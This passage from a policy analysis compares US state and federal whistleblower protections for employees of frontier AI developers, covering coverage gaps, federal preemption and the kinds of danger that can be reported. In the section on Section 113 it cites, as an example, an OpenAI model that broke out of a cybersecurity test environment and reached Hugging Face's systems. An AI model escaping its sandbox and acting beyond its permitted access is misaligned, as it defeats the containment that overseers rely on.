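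Illinois legislators drew on New York's legislation as well as California's. They required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as New York does, rather than within California's 15 days. They also adopted New York's rule that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. Their requirement that developers "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" repeats a passage from the early RAISE drafts that New York had since dropped. They did not revive the broader whistleblower section from those drafts.

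### What Illinois changed

Section 20 differs from SB 53 partly because Illinois has different institutions. It adds the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to the bodies that may receive a report and lets covered employees use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. It refers to the Illinois Whistleblower Act for general employment law.

Much of the enforcement also depends on that act. SB 315 lists the violations for which a large developer can be fined, such as failing to publish a required document, and retaliation is not among them. SB 315 also creates no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue under it. An employee who lost her job after making a report would therefore have to sue under the Whistleblower Act.

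Legislators amended the Whistleblower Act at the same time, adding a sentence that forbids any employer to retaliate against an employee "for disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation" of SB 315. The new sentence applies to all employees, not only covered ones, and does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Section 20 also expressly preserves the rights of employees who are not covered to report violations. A software engineer with no safety duties who learned that her company had lied about its safety framework could rely on the Whistleblower Act, even though section 20 would not protect her.

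The Whistleblower Act also fills a gap that Illinois copied from California. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 lets employees use the internal channel if they report in "good faith", but protects them from retaliation only if they meet the stricter test of "reasonable cause to believe". An employee who reported honestly but on weak evidence could lose her anonymity, and then her job, without having a claim under SB 53's clause. Section 20 has the same mismatch, but the Illinois Whistleblower Act requires only a good-faith belief and covers reports to supervisors, senior officers and board members, so it should protect most employees in that position.

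Illinois legislators included the clause even though their state's Whistleblower Act already covered dangers that break no law. The clause added the anonymous channel, the notices and an explicit ban on contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. New York's strong general law may have made it easier to accept leaving the clause out, but the Illinois bill shows that such a law did not make the omission inevitable.

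The copied clause also has a drafting problem. SB 315 exempts from public records requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but section 30 concerns how the law relates to other legal duties, and the employee reports come under section 20. The reference may be left over from a draft with different section numbers. A court might well treat it as an obvious mistake, and another exemption might apply, but for now the law does not clearly keep employees' reports confidential. Unlike SB 53, it also does not require the state to publish an annual summary of those reports. Illinois's yearly report has to cover only critical safety incidents and other information that the state agency considers relevant.

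It is also uncertain how future federal rules would affect the whistleblower clause. SB 315 requires the state agency to designate one or more federal standards for incident reporting and audits that meet the bill's conditions. A developer that chooses to follow such a standard "shall be deemed in compliance with this Act" to the extent that it meets the standard. An Illinois developer might therefore argue that following a federal standard also satisfies the whistleblower clause, even though a standard can qualify without protecting employees. The words "to the extent" give an employee a good answer to that argument, but Illinois could have avoided it by limiting the provision to the duty to report incidents, as New York does.

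Supporters of SB 315 treated the clause as one of its main features. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* lists whistleblower protection alongside risk assessments, incident reports and audits. When the House passed the bill, Didech told WAND television that the bill's transparency and reporting provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California", and presented "strong whistleblower protections" and audits as additions. New York's law had no such clause, but California's clause had been in force for almost five months.

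*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they now form a national standard in practice. This fairly describes the transparency rules, since a developer can hardly publish a different safety framework for each state. Whistleblower protection is less uniform because it usually depends on where a person works. A safety researcher in Chicago will have an anonymous internal channel by law from 1 January 2027, when section 20 takes effect. Her colleague in New York will have one only if the company chooses to provide it or extends a channel that another state requires.

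### Bills elsewhere

Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state to pass a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. By that count, Michigan's HB 4668, Utah's HB 286 (which the White House reportedly opposed) and a Massachusetts bill modelled on SB 1047 had not become comparable laws by July 2026. Colorado's 2025 bill, HB25-1212, apparently covered only whistleblowers, so it would not have counted as comprehensive even if it had passed. Illinois enacted SB 315 rather than an earlier frontier AI bill, HB 3506.

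The table separates the RAISE Act as Bores and Gounardes introduced it from the law that New York now has.

| Bill | Main sponsors | California source | Whistleblower clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, as introduced (A6453 and S6953, March 2025) | Bores (D), Gounardes (D) | SB 1047 | Yes, section 1422 | Replaced by later versions |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (S8828 and A9449, 2026) | Bores (D), Gounardes (D) for the original act | SB 53 | No | Enacted; enforcement from January 2027 |
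| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Edly-Allen (D), Didech (D), with support from both parties | SB 53 | Yes, section 20, plus an amendment to the Whistleblower Act | Enacted July 2026; clause takes effect January 2027 |

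## The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have tried two ways to pass federal whistleblower protections for AI. Grassley's AIWPA deals only with whistleblowers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included a whistleblower clause in a large House package of AI legislation that would also displace many state laws. Neither approach had produced a law by the start of December 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse in early January 2027.

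### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the AIWPA on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792. The bill has five cosponsors: the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which handles employment law. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House.

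The AIWPA would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, as well as reports of illegal conduct. It therefore addresses the same weakness in older law as SB 1047 and SB 53, but takes its wording from federal law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion article (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), notes that federal whistleblower law has used "substantial and specific" for decades, though only to protect government employees. The article calls the AIWPA the strongest of the current federal proposals, partly because employees could report dangers that fall below SB 53's catastrophic threshold. A federal statute would also protect a researcher in New York or Texas on the same terms as one in San Francisco.

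Twenty-two groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the Senate committee, later in 2025 to support the bill. The signatories, listed by Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the National Employment Law Project, and technology groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Knowledge. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors in California, also signed.

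Like SB 53's sponsors that spring, the groups argued that insiders were often the first to warn about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

The letter did not get the committee to act on the bill. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792* (2026), still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action. A committee chair can generally block a bill by not scheduling it, so Grassley looked for ways to bring the bill to the Senate floor without the committee.

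He and Coons first offered nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Because Congress passes this defence bill every year, legislators often try to attach proposals that would struggle to get a vote of their own. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the AIWPA its best chance of reaching a vote. Such an amendment becomes law only if the Senate adopts it and negotiators from both chambers keep it in the final text, and the outcome of this one is unclear.

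In late September, Grassley tried to pass the AIWPA itself by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), an article dated 5 November. Under that procedure, the Senate passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, because the article describes the bill as still pending.

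It is unclear who blocked the AIWPA or why, and Legal 500 names no objector. Senators can tell their party's leaders privately that they will object, which often ends an attempt before anyone objects in public. They can also object for reasons unrelated to a bill's merits, such as wanting the committee to consider it first. The failure therefore shows that the AIWPA lacked unanimous consent, but it says little about how many senators would have voted against it.

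### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the draft as covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The draft's rules for frontier developers resembled SB 53's, with the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million revenue test for a large developer.

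Section 113 of U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in a version dated 2 June, contains a whistleblower clause. Its structure follows the AIWPA, and it did not come from SB 53. The clause protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, who report to a regulator, the federal Attorney General, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and may go to federal court if the Secretary has not decided the case within 180 days.

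Section 113 has no equivalent of SB 53's "covered employee" and does not require an anonymous internal channel. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, described the draft as remarkably similar to all three state frameworks, including on whistleblower protections. That is fair for the transparency rules but not for section 113, and New York's law has no whistleblower clause. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) more accurately traces the whistleblower provisions to earlier bipartisan bills. Obernolte himself had introduced the House version of the AIWPA.

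However, the draft protects fewer kinds of report than the AIWPA. The AIWPA's definition of "AI violation" includes a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, but section 113 of the draft limits the term to "any violation of Federal law, as well as any related rules and regulations" that concerns the development, deployment or operation of AI. The draft also leaves out the AIWPA's separate protection for reports of security vulnerabilities.

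An example from Sayidali and colleagues shows the difference. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned a federal agency. The AIWPA would have protected her if she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. Section 113's main definition would have covered her only if she believed the company was violating a federal law, and running a test in a badly sealed environment might not violate one.

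She might also have argued that she was protected by another part of section 113, which covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal civil service statute, section 2302(b) of title 5. One of those paragraphs protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court could decide that the cross-reference extends the same protection to AI workers, or that a disclosure "under" those paragraphs must come from a government employee, since they apply to nobody else. The first reading gives the words more purpose in a clause about private employers, but relying on it would be a considerable risk for an employee. Copying the AIWPA's definition into section 113 would have removed the doubt.

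The draft's own rules would have reduced the problem, because breaking them would have violated federal law. For instance, an employee could have reported that her company had misled the government in its response to an audit. But the audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The whistleblower clause, section 113, had no expiry date, so it could have stayed in force after the audit rules lapsed, when employees would have had fewer violations to report.

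Putting the whistleblower clause in a larger package also had a disadvantage, because people who agreed about protecting whistleblowers divided over the package as a whole. The clause, section 113, took up about nine pages of the draft. Lieu had co-sponsored the AIWPA in the House, but he and the other leaders of a House commission on AI declared that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix reported. Public Knowledge had signed the letter supporting the AIWPA, but it criticised the draft's preemption of state laws, as did Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

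### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the package by subject and sent each part to the committee responsible. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

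U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no whistleblower clause, and nothing in it would prohibit a developer from firing an employee who alerts the government to an imminent catastrophic risk. Its nine sections require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed such a risk.

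Employees could use one provision without any special status. The Commerce Department would have to create a way for any "member of the public" to report a critical safety incident confidentially. This would be a weak substitute for a whistleblower clause:

- It covers only incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over the model. Only large developers have a channel for reporting a catastrophic risk that has not yet caused an incident.
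- Officials must review every report from a developer, but they "may" review a report from the public.
- Confidentiality would help only until the employer worked out who had made the report. In a small team, that might not take long.

The sponsors' reasons for dropping section 113 are uncertain, but the way they divided the package suggests a likely explanation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act mainly to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Because section 113 gave the Labor Department new cases to decide, keeping it would probably have involved the House's labour committee as well, which could have slowed the bill down. Obernolte also already had a separate bill on the subject, the AIWPA's companion. He could have dropped the clause for either reason without opposing it.

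Anthropic also gave lawmakers a draft federal bill, according to news reports in October 2026. The company had praised the whistleblower protections in SB 53 a year earlier, but it is unclear whether its draft includes any.

### The effect of preemption on state clauses

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. When a federal law overrides part of a state law, the rest can remain in force. Depending on its wording, a federal law could therefore override SB 53's transparency rules and leave SB 53's whistleblower clause in force.

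The June draft and the FRONTIER Act were worded differently. The table shows the most likely effect of each on California law and on other states' general whistleblower laws.

| State provision | June draft, section 121 | FRONTIER Act as introduced, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's transparency and incident-reporting rules | Largely displaced for three years | Displaced |
| SB 53's ban on retaliation | Uncertain | Probably survives |
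| SB 53's anonymous internal channel | Uncertain, and more exposed than the ban | Probably survives, except perhaps the updates to employees |
| General whistleblower laws, such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 | Survive | Survive |

Section 121 of the draft would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws "of general applicability" and rules about what happens once a model is deployed. SB 53's whistleblower clause could not have qualified as a general law because it applies only to frontier developers. California's ability to enforce it would have depended on whether a rule about how a company treats its staff counts as regulating the development of a model.

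The proposed preemption probably does not cover California's ban on retaliation, because a developer can comply with the ban without changing how it trains or tests a model. California also put the ban in its Labor Code, separately from the transparency rules. The internal reporting channel is more likely to be preempted because it requires developers to investigate safety concerns, which comes closer to regulating their work on a model. The exception for deployed models would have been a further defence against preemption for reports about a model already on the market.

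However, a developer would have had a serious argument that section 113 was meant to replace the state whistleblower clauses, because Congress would have been enacting its own in the same statute. A court might have agreed. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", without an exception for whistleblower protection. DLA Piper also thought the draft could preempt all three. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids this problem with a sentence that preserves employees' rights under state law, but section 113 has no such sentence.

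If section 113 had replaced California's clause, contractors who tested models for a frontier developer would have gained protection for reporting breaches of federal law, since SB 53 does not cover contractors. But the developer's own safety researchers would have lost SB 53's clear protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no law, and would have had to rely on the uncertain reference to the civil service statute.

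Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The bill defines transparency and incident reporting as disclosures or reports "by a developer". An engineer who goes to the California Attorney General against her employer's wishes is not making a report by the developer, so Section 9 should not preempt a law that protects her.

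The monthly updates that SB 53 requires are the most vulnerable to federal preemption. The FRONTIER Act's definition of transparency includes a developer's disclosures to any "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risks. A company could argue that an update to an employee about its investigation is such a disclosure. It is also unclear whether "new" obligations include those a state imposed before the federal law, as California did.

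Even if SB 53's whistleblower clause survived the FRONTIER Act, it would cover less. The clause protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, which would no longer apply once federal law displaced them. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, would fill most of that gap because it protects reports of both federal and state violations. An employee who reported that her company had ignored its federally required safety framework would have a claim under section 1102.5, though not under SB 53. In a state with neither kind of law, she might have no claim.

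The Trump administration has also tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot override state law by executive order. The task force could still ask a court to rule that an existing federal law or the Constitution overrides a state's rules. Congress has been less willing to block state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the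 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. On 19 November 2026, she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. That approach would preserve SB 53's whistleblower clause, since the FRONTIER Act as introduced offers employees no stronger protection. If the revised bill had its own clause, someone would have to decide whether a state law that protected more kinds of report but fewer people was stricter overall. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

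State legislators are still writing new whistleblower clauses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, told a panel on 1 December that he would reintroduce a bill to protect employees who disclose problems. He had withdrawn the bill earlier in the year. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia also criticised a three-year preemption provision in the federal proposal, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so his objection applies more strongly to it.

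### The position in December 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the House might vote on a recombined package in December. There was no sign of either by 2 December. The bill's sponsors were reportedly still rewriting it in late November, and Keith's account of the panel on 1 December mentions no hearing or vote. The AIWPA was still pending on 5 November, and no later action on it is known. The annual defence bill was the most likely way for the AIWPA's text to become law before January, if Grassley and Coons's amendment was still part of the negotiations.

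The midterm elections on 3 November changed the prospects for both routes. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley and Obernolte, the lead sponsors of the AIWPA and the FRONTIER Act, are Republicans, and their party will lose control of the committees. But the bills have Democratic cosponsors, and a new chair of the Senate labour committee could give the AIWPA its first hearing.

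The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills do not carry over, so supporters of the AIWPA and the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce them, find cosponsors and wait for new committee referrals. They can reuse the text, but Democrats have less reason to accept compromises they made in the minority. Rebecca Kern, a journalist at The Capitol Forum, made this point in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) and suggested that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards instead.

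The committee system could again separate whistleblower protection from the rest of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select committee on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, as Lau and colleagues note. Without a select committee, a broad AI bill with a whistleblower clause would, like the June draft, have to either go through several committees at once or be split into parts, in which case the clause might not advance.

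## Who is protected

The federal and state texts differ most over whom they protect. The AIWPA would cover nearly everyone a company pays or has paid for work, while SB 53 gives full protection only to some of a developer's own staff. SB 1047's coverage was closer to the AIWPA's.

### SB 1047's definition

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have protected all of a developer's employees, whatever their job, and its corporate officers. It also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but only if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". The bill would therefore have protected a developer's own accountant who reported a dangerous model, but not an accountant at an outside firm.

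It also covered employees of a developer's contractors and subcontractors, which, like the developer, would have been banned from silencing or punishing their employees. For example, a testing company could not have fired one of its own staff for telling the Attorney General about a client's model. Developers would also have had to open their internal reporting channel to these employees, with the same anonymity and protection from retaliation that their own staff had.

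However, the definition took the meaning of "contractor or subcontractor" from section 1777.1 of the Labor Code, which concerns companies on public works projects. SB 53's draft of 27 February 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), appears to write out the same definition, beginning with "a firm, corporation, partnership, or association and its responsible managing officer". A freelance biologist is not obviously any of these. A court would probably have protected her anyway, because legislators clearly meant to include outsiders who assess risk, but the developer could have argued that she was not covered.

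### How SB 53 dropped contractors

The February draft of SB 53 kept SB 1047's list of protected outsiders but banned only developers from retaliating, so it would not have stopped a testing company from punishing its own employee. The July draft banned contracts that silenced outside testing firms, but that ban did not mention retaliation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A developer could therefore apparently have stopped hiring a firm that reported it.

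The September amendments removed both protections, and it is unclear who asked for this. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

The same amendments also narrowed SB 53's definition of a covered employee to one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 1047 had required only that outsiders such as contractors be "involved with" comparable work. An employee who occasionally helps with safety tests therefore has a weaker claim under SB 53 than a contractor doing the same work would have had under SB 1047.

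### The two tiers in SB 53

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee in California who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. Only covered employees have protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. SB 53's whistleblower clause, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, expressly preserves the general law for "employees who are not covered employees", according to FindLaw's copy.

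The clause also protects covered employees who report violations of SB 53, so they have two laws to rely on. The Institute for Law & AI finds this division odd because many of SB 53's duties have little to do with safety incidents. An employee who compiles a developer's transparency reports might be the first to notice a false statement in one, but unless she also works on incident risk, only section 1102.5 protects her.

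SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" to define who is a covered employee, and a covered employee may report a danger before it harms anyone. The San Francisco Public Press misread this definition when it reported that the law protects reports of only four types of critical safety incident, three of which require that someone has already suffered injury or death.

### Broad and narrow readings of "covered employee"

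The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad and a narrow reading of the term. The broad reading could include a large share of a developer's staff. For example, anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for addressing the risk of unauthorised access to a model's weights, which can be a critical safety incident. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

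The September text seems to weaken the security example. The institute quotes a definition that counts stolen weights if the theft leads to loss of property, but the analysis of the September text by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions only death or bodily injury. A security engineer could still argue that stolen weights might help someone build a weapon. The legislature also replaced "employee" with "covered employee", which counts against the broadest reading because the change would have achieved little if nearly everyone remained covered.

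Developers have some influence over who is protected. A company could write job descriptions that make only a small team "responsible for" incidents, although a court might look at what people actually do. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights. A notice is useful evidence that the employer considered the recipient covered, unless the company sends it to everyone as a precaution.

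The employee must also work for a frontier developer. In January 2026, the institute listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. Other companies have probably passed it since. But developers often do not publish how much computing power they use, so employees may not know whether the clause applies to their company.

### The AIWPA and other states

As introduced on 15 May 2025, the AIWPA protects a "covered individual" regardless of role. The term includes "an employee, including a former employee" and "an independent contractor, including a former independent contractor". The definition of "employer" in the U.S. Congress text covers practically any business that pays such a person for work, so the bill would apply to a small start-up, a testing company or a bank that uses AI, as well as to a frontier developer.

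The AIWPA's payment requirement may leave two gaps. It would probably exclude unpaid advisers, whom SB 1047 covered. An employee of a testing company could sue that company for dismissing her, but if the developer demanded her removal from a project, it could argue that it was not her employer because it did not pay her directly. The House discussion draft of June 2026 covered the same groups of workers.

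New York has no whistleblower clause written for AI, but under section 740 it protects more kinds of workers than California does. Illinois uses SB 53's definition of a covered employee, but that definition matters less there because of the state's general Whistleblower Act.

### A contractor, an engineer and a former employee

Suppose a frontier developer hires a freelance biologist for six weeks to test whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. She finds that it can, and managers decide to release the model anyway, which breaks no law. She reports this to a government body that the relevant statute allows her to contact, and the developer ends her contract.

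Suppose a staff engineer who maintains the billing system comes across the test results in an internal document and reports the danger. Or suppose a former member of the safety team reports it after leaving, and the developer responds by cancelling her vested equity. The table shows whether each text covers these people, leaving aside whether the danger itself would qualify.

| Text | Freelance tester | Billing engineer | Former safety employee |
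|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (August 2024, vetoed) | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| SB 53, draft of February 2025 | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| SB 53, as enacted (September 2025) | Only if legally an employee | Almost certainly not | Unclear |
| AIWPA, as introduced (May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York section 740 (in force since 2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 and Whistleblower Act (2026) | Only if legally an employee | Yes, under the Whistleblower Act | Unclear |

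The biologist may still be protected in California despite the removal of contractors, because she may legally be an employee even if the company calls her a contractor. Under section 2775 of the Labor Code, a company must generally prove, among other things, that a contractor's work is outside the usual course of its business. A developer that tests every model before release would struggle to prove this about a tester, unless one of this rule's many exemptions applied.

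Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, also points to California's "expansive definitions of 'employee'" and its joint-employer rules. It suggests that developers check whether their contractors comply with SB 53.

If the biologist counted as an employee, she would almost certainly be a covered employee, because her whole job was to assess a catastrophic risk. But she would have to show that she was an employee before a court considered whether the developer had retaliated. If she worked for a testing company instead, she would have to show that the developer was her joint employer, which would be harder.

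The billing engineer can't make that argument, because she is undisputedly an employee and her job has nothing to do with safety incidents. Her best hope is to report a legal violation. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so if the company had promised to withhold any model with this ability, releasing it would break the law, and section 1102.5 would protect her report. If the framework were vaguer, she would have less to report.

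Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, suggests another option, suing over a dismissal that violates public policy. California courts allow such suits regardless of SB 53's definitions, but they generally require the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. The billing engineer would therefore face much the same difficulty as under section 1102.5.

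All of these texts would protect a covered person whose employer dismissed her for a report she made while working there. But SB 1047 and SB 53 do not mention people who report after they leave, and SB 53 defines a covered employee by her current responsibilities. The AIWPA forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, so it fits disputes like the one over OpenAI's exit agreements much better.

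### The case for a narrow class

The Institute for Law & AI sees one advantage in SB 53's definition, which covers employees who work on critical safety incidents. These employees are probably the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. Under a broader definition, a state office with few AI specialists might have to sort through warnings from people who had misunderstood a test result.

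Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, gave the San Francisco Public Press a different reason. He said AI companies had warned that insiders could do harm by revealing proprietary information, and that if the law covered too many people, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". His defence of the compromise carries more weight than the same argument from a trade association because Encode wanted the bill to pass, though he also had an interest in defending the result.

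Protecting more people could expose more trade secrets, but SB 53 limits that risk because it does not protect leaks to the press. The cost of lawsuits is a better argument for protecting only a narrow class of people. SB 53 makes it easier than usual for employees to prove retaliation, and a company might settle a weak claim to avoid a trial. That could happen more often if the clause covered more people.

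Neither reason justifies leaving out the biologist. She knows more about the danger than most of the developer's own staff, and the company has already given her access to the information it wants to keep secret. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that outside evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't have the same conflicts of interest as insiders. They add that SB 53 lets a developer use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from warning a regulator.

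SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in testing each new model. The public can therefore learn that an outside company tested a model, but SB 53 does not protect the people who ran the tests if they disagree with the developer's account of the results.

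The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that the federal laws all protect contractors as well as employees. It also reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so SB 53's exclusion of contractors would leave out many workers. The Signals Network, which had supported an early draft of the bill, told the newspaper that the narrower coverage was "concerning".

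### California's 2026 law on AI auditors

California's AB 1405 protects staff at some outside evaluators, but not when they report a dangerous model. The bill, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors, which the state must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls comply with state law.

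Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not silence or punish an employee who reports to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that "the auditor is out of compliance" with the bill. An employee who tells the state that a client's model can help build a weapon is therefore not protected if the auditor has done its own job properly. Much of the wording comes from SB 1047, including the ban on using "terms and conditions of employment" to prevent a report.

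The biologist might still be protected indirectly. Auditors must give the client a report that includes the audit's results, so if her firm left out a danger it had found, she could report the omission. AB 1405 would then protect her from her own employer but not from the developer, because its whistleblower provision applies only to auditors. The provision might not cover her work at all, since testing a model for weapons knowledge is not necessarily an audit of compliance with state law.

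The legislature also passed a companion bill by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2026. A news article on the California State Senate website describes the two bills as the basis for a voluntary system of outside review, but it is unclear whether McNerney's bill protects the reviewers' employees.

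## What an employee may report

SB 1047, SB 53 and the AIWPA each protect a report only if it concerns a listed subject. All three cover reports that a developer has broken certain rules, as well as reports of some dangers that involve no violation. They differ most in how much harm an employee must foresee, and from what cause, when reporting a danger of the second kind.

### Critical harm and critical risk

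In SB 1047, the danger had to be an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the final text from the California Legislature defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
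- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity"

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so an employee's report would not have had to involve a particular number of casualties. The last item would have let her report a kind of danger that legislators had not thought of.

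The definition of critical harm was also too narrow for the whistleblower clause. The clause covered models of any size, but critical harm meant harm from a "covered model", one of the very large models the bill regulated, or from a derivative of one. A developer could have argued that a smaller model could not cause critical harm. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because it would have made the clause's reference to other models pointless.

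Early drafts of SB 53 replaced critical harm with "critical risk". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the version of 27 March 2025 defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Wiener had replaced an undefined phrase with a casualty figure, doubled the damage figure and dropped the item for comparable harms. By September he had lowered the casualty figure to 50, but he had also narrowed the list of causes.

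| | SB 1047, final text (August 2024) | SB 53, draft of 27 March 2025 | SB 53, as enacted (September 2025) | AIWPA, as introduced (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical risk | Catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific danger |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | No minimum |
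| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | No minimum |
| Harm must come from a single incident | No | Apparently not | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks directed by a person | Yes, on critical infrastructure | Apparently yes | No | Yes |
| Causes not on a list | Yes, if comparably severe | No | No | Yes |

### SB 53's test for danger

Under the enacted law, a covered employee may report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if that danger results from a catastrophic risk. No court appears to have applied these words yet, and much of what follows is therefore inferred from the text.

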